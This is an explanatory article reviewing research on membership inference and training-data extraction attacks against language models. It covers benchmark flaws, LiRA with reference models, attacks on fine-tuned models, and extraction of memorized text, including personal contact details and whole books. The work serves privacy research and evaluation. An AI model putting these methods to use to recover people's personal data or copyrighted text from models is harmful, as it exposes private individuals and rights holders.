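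If a blind classifier scores better than an attack, nobody can attribute the attack's score on that dataset to membership. This doesn't prove that the attack measures only dates, because the bag-of-words classifier learned from labelled examples and Min-K% had none. Measuring how much of the score comes from membership requires members and non-members that differ only by chance.

### MIMIR and one-sided deduplication

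The obvious remedy is to test a model whose developers set aside a random part of the data. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, a public collection with such a held-out portion. MIMIR, a benchmark that Duan and colleagues released in 2024, takes its members from the training portion and its non-members from the held-out portion.

A random split removes the difference in dates but leaves duplicates, since the same software licence or press release can appear in both portions. An attack that flags the held-out copy is marked wrong even though the model trained on nearly the same text, as with the syndicated news articles in the earlier fine-tuning experiment. Wang and colleagues call this "fuzzy membership".

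MIMIR discards non-members that share too many short word sequences with the training data. It doesn't apply the same filter to members, so the two groups differ. Suppose there are 100 members and 100 non-members, and 40 texts in each group contain a standard licence. The filter deletes the 40 non-members with the licence, because that text also occurs in the training data, and keeps the 40 members. A rule that calls every text with a licence a member now has a true-positive rate of 40% and no false positives. Wang and colleagues cite a bag-of-words classifier that reached an AUC of 0.86 on some MIMIR subsets.

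Attack scores on MIMIR fit this explanation. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* reports that the loss attack on a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model had an AUC of 0.93 on mathematics exercises and 0.88 on GitHub code, but only 0.57 on general web pages. The exercises and code are full of stock patterns, but they may also be easier to memorize, and MIMIR can't separate the two explanations.

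Near-copies make the member and non-member labels unreliable, but removing them from only one group makes the two groups unequal. Only the developer can avoid both problems, by removing duplicates from the whole collection and then splitting it at random before training. Papers on new attacks still use benchmarks with these flaws. *Gap-K%* (2026), for example, tests its method on WikiMIA and MIMIR, and describes MIMIR as designed to have minimal differences between the groups.

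### Splitting the data at a checkpoint

CheckMIABench, Wang and colleagues' benchmark, uses existing models to get a fair split between members and non-members. Some open developers publish the order of their training data along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They shuffle the data beforehand, so the texts before a checkpoint differ only by chance from those after it. For the saved model, the earlier texts are members and the later ones are non-members.

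For Pythia, Wang and colleagues used the checkpoint at step 97,000, near the end of the first pass through the deduplicated Pile. They took members from the steps before it and non-members from the next 1,500 steps, and tested the attacks on 1,000 of each. They first checked the split with blind classifiers, using four text representations and three kinds of classifier. The best AUC for each representation was between 0.490 and 0.505, so the classifiers couldn't distinguish members from non-members by the texts alone.

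They then ran six attacks (loss, zlib, Min-K%, Min-K%++, ReCaLL and MoPe) on five models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. MoPe makes small random changes to the model's weights and measures how the loss responds. All 30 AUCs were between 0.487 and 0.513, with standard errors of about 0.013, so none was significantly above chance. The best true-positive rate, the 2.5% mentioned earlier, came from MoPe on the smallest model and fell to 0.6% on the largest. With 1,000 non-members, a 1% false-positive cutoff depends on only ten texts, and the best of 30 such results could reach 2.5% by luck.

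The results on OLMo 7B were similar. The tested checkpoint came from step 400,000 of the 452,000 steps in the model's first pass over its training collection, Dolma. The blind classifiers scored between 0.491 and 0.496. ReCaLL had the highest AUC of the five attacks tested, 0.521, which is about 1.6 standard errors above chance. The best of five attacks could unremarkably score that high by chance. True-positive rates at a 1% false-positive rate ranged from 0.9% to 1.9%.

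The table compares these AUCs with those that *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* reports for the older benchmarks. The model sizes differ, so only large gaps in AUC are informative.

| Attack | WikiMIA (32 words), Pythia 6.9B | MIMIR average, Pythia 6.9B | Checkpoint split, Pythia 2.8B | Checkpoint split, OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.635 | 0.744 | 0.506 | 0.505 |
| Loss against zlib | 0.641 | 0.721 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
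| Min-K% | 0.695 | 0.737 | 0.489 | 0.504 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.700 | 0.671 | 0.489 | 0.490 |
| ReCaLL | 0.861 | 0.732 | 0.498 | 0.521 |

ReCaLL's large lead on WikiMIA probably comes from its prefix. The known non-members in the prefix are recent articles, which may make other recent articles easier to predict and so separate members from non-members by date. On MIMIR, which has no such date gap, ReCaLL does no better than the plain loss.

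The models may still leak information about their training data even though these attacks failed, because an average over 1,000 ordinary texts can easily miss rare but serious leaks. Suppose a model has memorized one training text in a thousand so thoroughly that the attack ranks it above every non-member. This would raise the AUC by only 0.0005, and there is a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 members would contain no such text. Wang and colleagues sampled the collection as a whole and note that attacks may still work on parts of it, such as the GitHub code. They tested no model above 7 billion parameters. The model had processed most of the members only once, often tens of thousands of steps before the checkpoint, so later training may have weakened whatever trace they left.

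Direct evidence also shows leakage that this test missed. Rossi and colleagues got a weak signal from the plain loss on random strings in Pythia's training data. Hayes and colleagues did better than chance on pre-training data by training many reference models, which took too much compute for Wang and colleagues to try.

### Newer attacks that report success

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report much higher scores, most of which depend on how the researchers chose their non-members. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* updates WikiMIA for current models, with members from 2015 and 2016 and non-members from March to September 2025. Its attack needs only generated text and repeatedly samples the next word at each point in a passage. One version, which counts how often the real word comes up, had an AUC of 0.902 on GPT-5, using at most 120 members and 120 non-members. But the two groups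 are now about nine years apart, so the score is open to the same objection as the original WikiMIA results.

*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) tests membership using a model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The attack records how attention patterns change from layer to layer and how they shift when the attacker drops words, replaces words or adds a prefix. A small neural network trained on labelled examples then uses these measurements to tell members from non-members. On WikiMIA, the attack reached an AUC of 0.996 with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, and on parts of MIMIR it was close to perfect.

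Neither benchmark provides comparable sets of member and non-member texts. Attention also depends on what a text is about, so a classifier trained on these labels can learn dates and stock phrases, much as the bag-of-words classifier did. The attack worked almost equally well on Pythia models trained with and without deduplication. Zaree and colleagues conclude that deduplication is a weak defence, but one would expect the same result if the classifier had learned to tell the two sets of texts apart by their content.

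They also used their score to rank passages that GPT-2 generated. The score's correlation with similarity to the source document was 0.48, against 0.32 for the best older score. The final measurement doesn't rely on the benchmark's labels. However, they kept only the 1,000 most similar and 1,000 least similar passages, which tends to inflate a correlation. One of their two examples of success is an alphabetical list of countries, which GPT-2 could have learned from many different pages.

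**Gradient drift.** In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) test a question-answer pair by updating the model's weights one gradient step to raise the loss on the answer, then measuring how the model's internal state changes. They report AUCs from 0.90 to 0.9998. They had fine-tuned the models on the members, so the results concern fine-tuning and provide little evidence about pre-training.

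Ranjan and colleagues say that members and non-members come from the same distribution, but their non-members are questions about later events or questions paired with plausible wrong answers. A model will usually give "Paris" a higher probability than "Lyon" as the capital of France, whether or not that question was in the fine-tuning set. The drift seems to matter little, because when they removed every measurement taken after the adjustment, the AUC for Llama on their WikiMIA questions fell only from 0.960 to 0.950.

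*Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4 to turn each record into four multiple-choice questions and labels the record a member if the target model answers at least two correctly. Chen and colleagues collected data newer than the models' cutoffs, fine-tuned the models on half of each dataset and kept the other half as non-members. This comparison is fair if the split was random. The average AUC over six models was 0.873, which is good evidence that fine-tuned models reveal facts from their fine-tuning data even through a text-only interface.

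The attack's results would be harder to interpret on pre-training data, because a model can learn the same fact from many pages. The cutoff of at least two correct answers out of four is also loose. If each question has four options, random guessing meets it about 26% of the time, so the rule would flag about a quarter of the records the model knows nothing about.

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is a separate component with its own training data. A common algorithm builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring strings, so an unusual string in the vocabulary can point to a source of that data. For example, OpenAI's vocabulary contains "davidjl", which comes from a Reddit user's data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) used this to test whether a whole website was in the training data.

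Training a tokenizer takes little compute, so researchers could train their own target tokenizers on a random half of 4,133 websites. A blind classifier, which does not use the target, had an AUC of 0.513, which confirms that the two halves were comparable. The best attack trains 96 more tokenizers, some with the website being tested and some without it, and checks which group shares more distinctive tokens with the target. Its AUC rose from 0.693 with a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens to 0.771 with 200,000, where it identified 34.6% of member websites at a 1% false positive rate.

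This is the best-controlled of the four results. It shows that a public vocabulary can reveal sources of a tokenizer's training data, though Tong and colleagues measured success only on their own tokenizers, not on commercial ones. Developers often build the tokenizer from the model's pre-training data, but a match doesn't prove that the model trained on the site or show anything about what its weights have memorized.

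### Better metrics and pooled evidence

In *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, Baidoo and Diboo (2026) urge researchers to stop relying on accuracy and AUC and instead report true-positive rates at false-positive rates of 1% or less, calibration errors and comparisons with random guessing. They also ask for members and non-members from the same period, which matters more than the choice of metric. The bag-of-words result on WikiMIA was already a true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, so a stricter metric would not have exposed the problem. They acknowledge that none of the usual metrics can separate memorization from flaws in the dataset.

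Their proposed replacement, HALOB-MIA, doesn't solve this. It fits a model to five attack signals using labelled members and non-members, so it would learn a difference in dates as readily as any other classifier. It then discards the sign of each fitted weight, which means a signal that indicates non-membership can raise the score. The final number averages members and non-members, so it doesn't measure how well the attack separates them.

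Pooling scores from many passages is a more promising approach. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) agree that most apparent successes came from badly designed tests, but argue that membership inference works when the tester has many documents. They combined paragraph scores into scores for documents and whole collections, and report the first successful attacks of this kind on pre-trained models.

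Averaging attack scores over a collection of texts can reveal membership even when the score for a single text is almost uninformative. Suppose an attack has an AUC of 0.52 on single texts, which the checkpoint results can't rule out. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, averaging over n texts increases the separation between members and non-members by a factor of √n. The AUC rises to about 0.69 for collections of 100 texts and 0.94 for collections of 1,000.

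Pooling amplifies every other difference between the groups by the same factor. A slight difference in style that gives a blind classifier an AUC of 0.52 on single texts would also grow to 0.94 over 1,000 of them, so pooled tests need more closely matched groups than single-text tests do. Pooled tests also check whether a developer trained on a collection, rather than on a particular text. A newspaper can use thousands of articles to test for its archive, but Maren Oduya has only one line on one page, which is too little to pool.

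## Membership tests on models trained for the purpose

The checkpoint tests relied on a split from someone else's training run. Researchers who train their own models can make the split themselves by training on a random half of a pool of texts and holding back the rest. Every label is then correct by construction, and the two halves differ only by chance, so a blind classifier has no systematic difference to exploit. Researchers can also redraw the split and retrain as often as their compute budget allows, to see how a given text scores in models that never trained on it.

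### How LiRA works

Carlini and colleagues introduced LiRA, a likelihood-ratio attack that uses this freedom to set a separate standard for each text. The attack has six steps.

1. Collect a pool of texts that resembles the target's training data and contains the texts to be tested.
2. Train many reference models with the target's architecture and training settings, each on a random half of the pool. About half of them will have trained on any given text.
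3. Compute the loss on one text under every reference model. This gives a group of "in" losses and a group of "out" losses.
4. Fit a normal curve to each group, which takes only a mean and a variance.
5. Compute the target model's loss on the text and divide the height of the "in" curve at that value by the height of the "out" curve.
6. Label the text a member if this ratio exceeds a cutoff, which the attacker sets using known non-members.

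The same reference models serve every text in the pool. Here are two texts with invented numbers.

| | Newsletter page | Licence notice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss in models trained on it | 2.85 | 0.49 |
| Mean loss in models not trained on it | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation of both groups | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Loss in the target model | 2.83 | 0.49 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.2 | 1.02 |

When both groups have the same standard deviation σ, the ratio is

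Λ = exp( [(loss − mean out)² − (loss − mean in)²] / 2σ² ).

For the newsletter page, this ratio is exp((0.17² − 0.02²)/0.02), or 4.2. LiRA ranks the page above the licence notice because the notice has nearly the same loss whether or not a model trained on it. The plain loss attack would rank the notice far above the page. A ratio of 4.2 is still modest evidence, since it raises odds of 1:99 to only about 4:99.

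Training "in" models requires the attacker to have the text before training starts. Carlini and colleagues therefore also describe an offline version that uses only "out" models and estimates how often such a model would have a loss as low as the target's. An attacker can train these models once and test any new text later. For the newsletter page, the estimate is 4.5% of the time.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test catches more members than the likelihood-ratio test at the same false-positive rate. Here that holds only among tests that use the loss alone, and only if the fitted curves are accurate.

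### Four thousand small models

The main obstacle is the amount of computation these tests require. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, a later version of the paper cited earlier, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 GPT-2-style models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web text. Earlier work of this kind had used fewer than 100,000 texts, while the largest runs in this study used over 50 million. Most attacks used 128 reference models, of which about 64 were trained on any given text and 64 were not. Using more would hardly have helped. In a trial on a 140-million-parameter model, increasing the number of reference models trained on a given text from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by 0.2%.

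To imitate ordinary pre-training, the researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of compute, and made a single pass over the data. The text counts below assume C4's average of about 400 tokens per text.

| Parameters | Training texts (approximate) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 4 million | 0.699 |
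| 302 million | 15 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 24 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 30 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 51 million | 0.553 |

These scores show that models retain a trace of texts they trained on only once, and that low-compute attacks on pre-training data failed at least partly because they were weak. But the trace is faint, since even an attacker with 128 reference models scores below 0.7.

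The results show no clear trend with model size, so they do not show that larger models are safer. Training settings also matter. The 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.678 after a normal one-pass run but 0.573 after the first pass of a ten-pass run, a difference Hayes and colleagues attribute to variation between runs and very different learning rates. That difference is about two thirds of the gap between the highest and lowest AUCs across the model sizes in the table. When they fixed the data at 8.3 million texts and changed only the model size, the true-positive rate rose steadily with size.

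Repetition had a much clearer effect. The attack had an AUC of 0.620 on a 44-million-parameter model that made one pass over its full dataset. When the same model made two passes over half the data, processing the same total number of tokens, the AUC was 0.744. At very low false-positive rates, however, the attack did slightly worse after the second pass than after the first.

With a smaller dataset and more passes, the attack became almost perfect. On about 500,000 texts, the AUC for the 140-million-parameter model was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and it approached 1 after thirteen. A small dataset alone did not have this effect. In single-pass runs on 50,000 to 10 million texts, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with around 1 million texts and was below 0.7 at both ends of that range. At the usual batch size, 50,000 texts amount to only about 390 training steps, so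 models trained on that few may have learned too little for the attack to identify their training texts.

### Which texts the attack catches

LiRA performed close to chance on the average text for most of a training run. Texts from the last batches were easier to detect, presumably because later updates had not yet overwritten their effect. Longer texts and texts with unusual words were also easier to detect. Duplicates seemed to matter little on average. Removing about 4% of C4 as near-duplicates lowered the AUC from 0.683 to 0.680, but that comparison doesn't measure how detectable a text with hundreds of copies is.

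An older experiment is consistent with longer texts being easier to identify as training data. Carlini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model for 20 passes on about half a million single sentences from Wikipedia. LiRA was right 65.6% of the time and identified 1.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Hayes and colleagues' attack was nearly perfect on a model of similar size, trained for the same number of passes on a similar number of texts, but those texts were whole web documents. The training settings also differed, so length may not be the only reason for the gap, but a single line with a name and a phone number is still much harder to identify as training data than a long article.

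Detectability did not predict extraction. When Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of the 1,000 top-scoring texts mentioned earlier, its probability of producing the next 50 was usually around 10⁻⁴⁴ or lower, for members and non-members alike. The later version of the paper corrects the probability for the most extractable case to about 0.67% per attempt, so roughly 340 attempts would give a 90% chance of success, not the 230,000 implied by the first version. The general finding still holds, but it comes from a 140-million-parameter model that could reproduce almost nothing. The two kinds of leak might overlap in a model that memorizes more.

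### When retraining changes the verdict

An AUC averages over many texts, but a person such as Maren Oduya would ask about one. To test how dependable a single verdict is, Hayes and colleagues trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same roughly 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed that sets the order of the data. They attacked all 127 models with the same reference models. The AUC varied little, with a mean of 0.752 and a standard deviation of 0.007, but many individual verdicts changed from one model to the next.

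They measured this with the flip rate, the chance that two of the retrained models lead to opposite verdicts on the same text. If the attack answers "member" for a share θ of the models, then

flip rate = 2θ(1 − θ),

which is 0 when all the verdicts agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. They counted a text as a coin flip if between 52 and 75 of the 127 verdicts were "member", a range that a fair coin would usually produce.

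| False-positive rate | Members caught | Members with coin-flip verdicts | Share of correct "member" verdicts that come from these texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 15.4% |
| 1% | 18.1% | 12.6% | 33.5% |
| 10% | 43.5% | 33.4% | 38.6% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a search found no clear example of a member that the attack caught consistently for this model, even allowing about one wrong verdict in nine. At the two stricter settings, non-members almost never had verdicts that resembled coin flips, because the attacker sets the cutoff well above nearly all of their scores.

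Hayes and colleagues conclude that a "member" verdict on such a text has about the same evidential weight as a coin toss, which seems too strong. If the attack flags a text in half of the models trained on it but in only 1% of models not trained on it, a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 50. A coin toss leaves the odds unchanged, because heads is equally likely in both cases. The experiment can't show how often the attack would flag a particular member in models not trained on it, since every member stayed in the training data for all 127 runs. But averaged over all texts, a flag at this setting multiplied the odds by about 18.

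Instability weakens a negative result far more than a positive one. The attack missed 82% of members at this setting, so when it doesn't flag a text, the odds of membership fall by only about 17%. A flag from a well-calibrated test would give Oduya real evidence, though not proof, that her page was in the training data. She would learn almost nothing if the test didn't flag her page, because it might have done so had the model been trained on the same data in a different order.

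These conditions also favoured the attacker, since the model trained on about a thirtieth of the text that the 20-token rule prescribes. In a more typical run, with a 140-million-parameter model and around 8 million texts, Hayes and colleagues had LiRA choose the likelier of the two explanations. LiRA correctly identified the average member in 54.3% of the models trained on it.

### Why fine-tuned models leak more

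Fine-tuning typically means several passes over a small dataset, and LiRA became nearly perfect under those conditions. If the developer started from an open-weight model, an attacker can also download that base model and use it as a reference model to see how fine-tuning changed each token's probability.

The attack in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares the correct token's log probability under the fine-tuned and base models, but only where the fine-tuned model's top guess for the next token is wrong. Training pushes up the probability p of the correct token with a force proportional to 1 − p, so it hardly affects tokens that the model already predicts with confidence. The attack's score is the sum of the rises in log probability after fine-tuning divided by the sum of the falls. If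 the rises total 6 and the falls total 2, the score is 3. A high score suggests membership.

GPT-2 was fine-tuned on 10,000 Wikipedia excerpts for three epochs, and another 10,000 excerpts served as non-members. The attack had an AUC of 0.984 and identified 66.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 4.1% for the plain loss attack. The stronger attack needs no training, just one pass of the text through each of the two models.

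The fine-tuning method affects the success of a membership test as much as the choice of attack does. For models fine-tuned on news articles, the table compares full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, with LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

| Model | All weights: AUC | All weights: true positives at 1% false positives | LoRA: AUC | LoRA: true positives at 1% false positives |
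|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 0.993 | 82.6% | 0.553 | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 0.998 | 98.6% | 0.835 | 7.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.999 | 99.0% | 0.840 | 17.6% |

Ilić and colleagues tested only one LoRA configuration, so the size of the gap may not carry over to others. In a separate run with 1,000 members, the attack on GPT-2 XL caught 54.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate after one training pass and 90.2% after three. Repetition therefore makes members easier to detect, but they can be detected without it if the dataset is small enough.

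Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, show why averaging the loss over a whole text obscures much of this signal. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 synthetic lessons for three passes. The loss per token fell by 0.393 on members and by 0.331 on non-members, so about five sixths of the improvement on members came from learning the genre. The loss on a few genre-specific terms also fell so much that those terms could dominate a text's average.

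Their attack slides short windows along the text and counts how often the fine-tuned model has a lower loss than the base model, no matter by how much, instead of taking an average. Over eleven datasets, its mean AUC was 0.839, against 0.754 for the best earlier attack, and its true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate was 14.6%, against 5.2%. In the checkpoint test, attacks on the pre-training data of a Pythia model of the same size had done no better than chance.

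The choice of dataset can change these numbers by a factor of ten or more, so a single leak rate for fine-tuned models would mean very little. In *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), a bag-of-words classifier identified at most 1.4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, so the split between members and non-members looks fair. On Llama 3.2 3B, the plain loss attack identified 2.8% of members in one medical dataset and 25.6% in another, while Min-K% identified 2.4% and 41.2%, respectively.

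### Larger models and weaker attackers

None of the models that Hayes and colleagues pre-trained had much more than 1 billion parameters, and the leading models are far larger. Their results don't show whether membership inference would work better or worse on those models. With the data held fixed, more parameters made members easier to detect, but developers of larger models also use more data, which reduces each text's influence. The effects of repetition, late position and length are more likely to hold for larger models than any particular AUC. A document that is repeated several times, or used near the end of training, is probably at more risk than the one-pass averages suggest.

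Hayes and colleagues present their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve. The results are a useful benchmark but not a mathematical limit, because LiRA reduced each text to one average loss. When an average of the model's raw output scores was used instead, the AUC on the 140-million-parameter model fell from 0.678 to 0.576. Both attacks on fine-tuned models improved by using scores for individual tokens or short windows. Combining such scores with reference models might also reveal more about pre-training data.

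Few attackers could afford to run LiRA on a large pre-trained model. For the largest model in the C4 experiments, training 128 reference models takes about 2.6 trillion tokens in total. Carlini and colleagues found that the attack works as well when the reference data does not overlap with the target's, so the attacker doesn't need the developer's dataset. An attacker can also use fewer reference models. RMIA, a related attack that also compares each text with a sample of other texts, reached an AUC of 0.643 on the 140-million-parameter model with only four "in" models and four "out" models. But each of those eight still takes as much compute to train as the target. Hayes and colleagues also copied the target's training settings exactly, so their results don't show how much worse the attack would perform if the attacker guessed them wrong.

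Attacking fine-tuned models requires no such effort. The two recent attacks require only access to token probabilities and a downloadable base model, and Chen and colleagues report that theirs still beats earlier attacks when the reference model is a poor match. If a hospital fine-tuned an open-weight model on 10,000 patient notes and released the weights, anyone with modest hardware could run these attacks on the model. In experiments by Ilić and colleagues, fine-tuning and attacking a model took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

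## Measuring memorized text in open-weight models

A person needs a copy of a patient's notes to run a membership test on them, but can extract training text from a model without already having any of it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of training passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, by sampling text from it and sorting the results.

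### Generating, ranking and checking

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" targets GPT-2 because its training text came from public web pages, so the attack would expose nothing that was still private. OpenAI had not released that text as a dataset, so the researchers couldn't tune the attack to it.

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" generated 600,000 passages of 256 tokens each from GPT-2. A third started from an empty prompt, a third also used extra randomness over the first 20 tokens to vary the openings, and a third continued five to ten tokens of text from the web. The study then ranked the passages with six membership scores, including the model's loss, that loss relative to the passage's zlib-compressed size, and that loss relative to a smaller GPT-2's. It took 100 passages from the top 1,000 for each of the 18 combinations of prompt type and score,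 and searched for them online. OpenAI checked all 1,800 against the training data, and 604 contained memorized text.

The number of memorized passages found by membership inference depended heavily on the score used to rank the generated text. When GPT-2 generated text from an empty prompt, only 9 of the 100 passages chosen by plain loss contained memorized text, because the model also gives high probability to loops such as "I love you" repeated over and over. With the zlib score, which discounts repetitive text, the count was 59, and it rose to 67 when the prompts came from the web.

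On Pythia's pre-training data, the same zlib score did no better than chance at separating ordinary members from ordinary non-members, because an ordinary member has very little detectable effect on the model. The task here was only to find a few extreme cases in a very large set of texts, and text that a model can recite tends to have an extreme score. GPT-2's average loss on its training text was only about 10% lower than on other text, but its loss on some passages was far below the average.

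Most of the 604 passages were impersonal, such as news, error logs and licences. Outside news stories, 46 contained people's names. Contact details appeared in 32 passages, half for businesses and half for private individuals. One passage gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, all correct. GPT-2 also combined memorized fragments into false statements, which can harm the people they describe. One passage described a real 2013 murder but named as the killer someone who had died in a 2016 nightclub shooting.

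The 604 passages are about 0.1% of everything generated, but this is a lower bound, because nobody checked the other 598,200.

### How often a text has to appear

One page in GPT-2's training data listed links to Reddit discussions, some of them hundreds of times. Carlini and colleagues used this page to measure how repetition affects memorization in real data. They gave each of three GPT-2 models the opening that all the links share, sampled 10,000 continuations and looked for the listed links.

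The largest model produced all ten links that appeared at least 33 times and none that appeared 17 times or fewer. The 345-million-parameter model produced four of those ten, and another four after the researchers supplied six more characters and searched more extensively. The 117-million-parameter model needed that help to produce even the link that appeared 359 times.

All these repeats were on one page, so removing duplicate pages would not have removed them. The same is true of nine random strings that the attack recovered, each from a single document. The least repeated appeared ten times. GPT-2's training made about 12 passes over the data, so ten appearances meant roughly 120 exposures, and 33 meant roughly 400. A model trained in one pass might need more copies to memorize a string, though the results also suggest that larger models need fewer.

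### The 50-token test

How much memorized text GPT-2 reproduced depended heavily on the prompt. It continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of pi, but continued "pi is 3.14159" with 799. Carlini and colleagues found 273 memorized passages using prompts from the web, but could not reliably reproduce any of them by reusing the same prompts. GPT-2 reproduced nearly all of them when given all the text leading up to the memorized part.

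In the standard test of memorization, a tester takes a 100-token passage from the training data, prompts the model with the first 50 tokens, and generates the next 50 by picking the most likely token at each step. If they match the original exactly, the passage counts as extracted. Researchers call this discoverable extraction. It measures what the model has stored, and an attacker without the first half of the passage may recover much less.

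The standard test for memorized text picks the most likely token every time, so it can miss text that the model would often produce in normal use. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. With random sampling, Llama 1 13B continues one passage exactly as in the book 14.3% of the time. A slightly different continuation has a probability of 14.8%, so the standard test produces that one and records a failure.

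Probabilistic extraction instead computes the chance of the exact continuation, by multiplying the probabilities of its 50 tokens. This takes one pass of the text through the model and no sampling, but it requires the token probabilities, which is one reason the work concentrates on open-weight models. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the attacker needs

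n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

Small differences in the token probabilities have an enormous effect on n.

| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 tokens | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60% | 4 |
| 90% | 0.5% | about 580 |
| 87.1% | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 70% | 0.0000018% | about 170 million |

A passage that a model produces once in 1,000 tries on average has only a 63% chance of appearing in the first 1,000 tries. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least this high, 0.1%. This standard is demanding for 50 tokens of prose, because at most three of the tokens can have a probability of 10% or less.

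### Allowing small differences

Exact matching misses memorized passages that the model reproduces with a changed comma or spelling. Near-verbatim extraction accepts any continuation within a fixed number of edits of the original, usually five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens. Adding up the probabilities of all those continuations is difficult because there are so many. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion 50-token texts differ from the original in at most two places. Sampling avoids the sum but can take about 100,000 samples per passage to give a reliable estimate near the 0.1% threshold.

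Cooper and colleagues use beam search, which extends several partial continuations at once and keeps the most probable ones at each step (here, 20). They then add up the probabilities of the final continuations that are close enough to the original. This sum is a lower bound on the total probability of all such continuations, because the search can miss some but can't overcount them. It takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. For the *Gatsby* passage, the bound is 71.6%, five times the probability of the exact text.

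They applied four versions of the test to OLMo 2 32B, using passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data.

| Continuation tested | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token at each step | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Random sampling, total probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

For the same model and text, the share of passages counted as extracted therefore varies fourfold with the definition of extraction. Rates stayed near zero on Wikipedia text from after the training cutoff, so the higher rates under looser definitions were not simply due to text that a model could predict without having trained on it.

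For *Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B, allowing five edits added 1,606 passages that the exact test had missed. The exact wording of 1,289 of them could not appear, because sampling was limited to the 40 most likely tokens at each step and at least one correct token was not among them. Typical differences included a space after a dash. This tolerance suits prose and copyright questions better than personal data, because a paragraph is still recognizable with one wrong token, but one wrong digit makes a phone number incorrect.

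### Two hundred books

These rates are averages over many sources, so they are a poor guide to any one source. In the study of books cited at the start, Cooper and colleagues measured how much of each of 200 books from Books3 was memorized by each of 14 open-weight models. They drew 100 of the books at random and picked the other 100 to include popular titles, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

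For each book, they ran the probabilistic test on 100-token windows starting every ten characters, which takes about 27,000 tests for *Gatsby*. They then computed coverage, the share of the book's characters inside at least one extracted 50-token continuation. The table gives coverage for the first *Harry Potter* book and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, at three minimum probabilities.

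| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

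All three models trained on Books3, but most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*, with coverage below 2% even at the 0.1% minimum. Training on a book is therefore not enough for a model to memorize it. Llama 3.1 70B's extraction rate on random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%, yet it had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. A developer who reported only the 0.6% rate would be accurate but could mislead Orwell's publisher about how much of the book the model had memorized.

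Larger models generally memorized more, as did newer Llama models compared with older ones of similar size. But models of similar size from different developers differed widely. Llama 3.1 70B had 49.1% coverage of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek and Qwen models of about the same size had 3.9% and 5.8%. Coverage also depended on the length of the prompt. With 800 tokens of preceding text instead of 50, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

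Every window starts with 50 tokens of the true text, so high coverage alone does not mean that someone could read the book from the model. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B with a single short prompt, the book's first six tokens, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search to produce 50 tokens at a time, with only the model's own output as context once the text grew beyond 3,000 tokens. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so they added the next chapter heading each time. This produced nearly the whole 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in formatting, such as spacing and capital letters.

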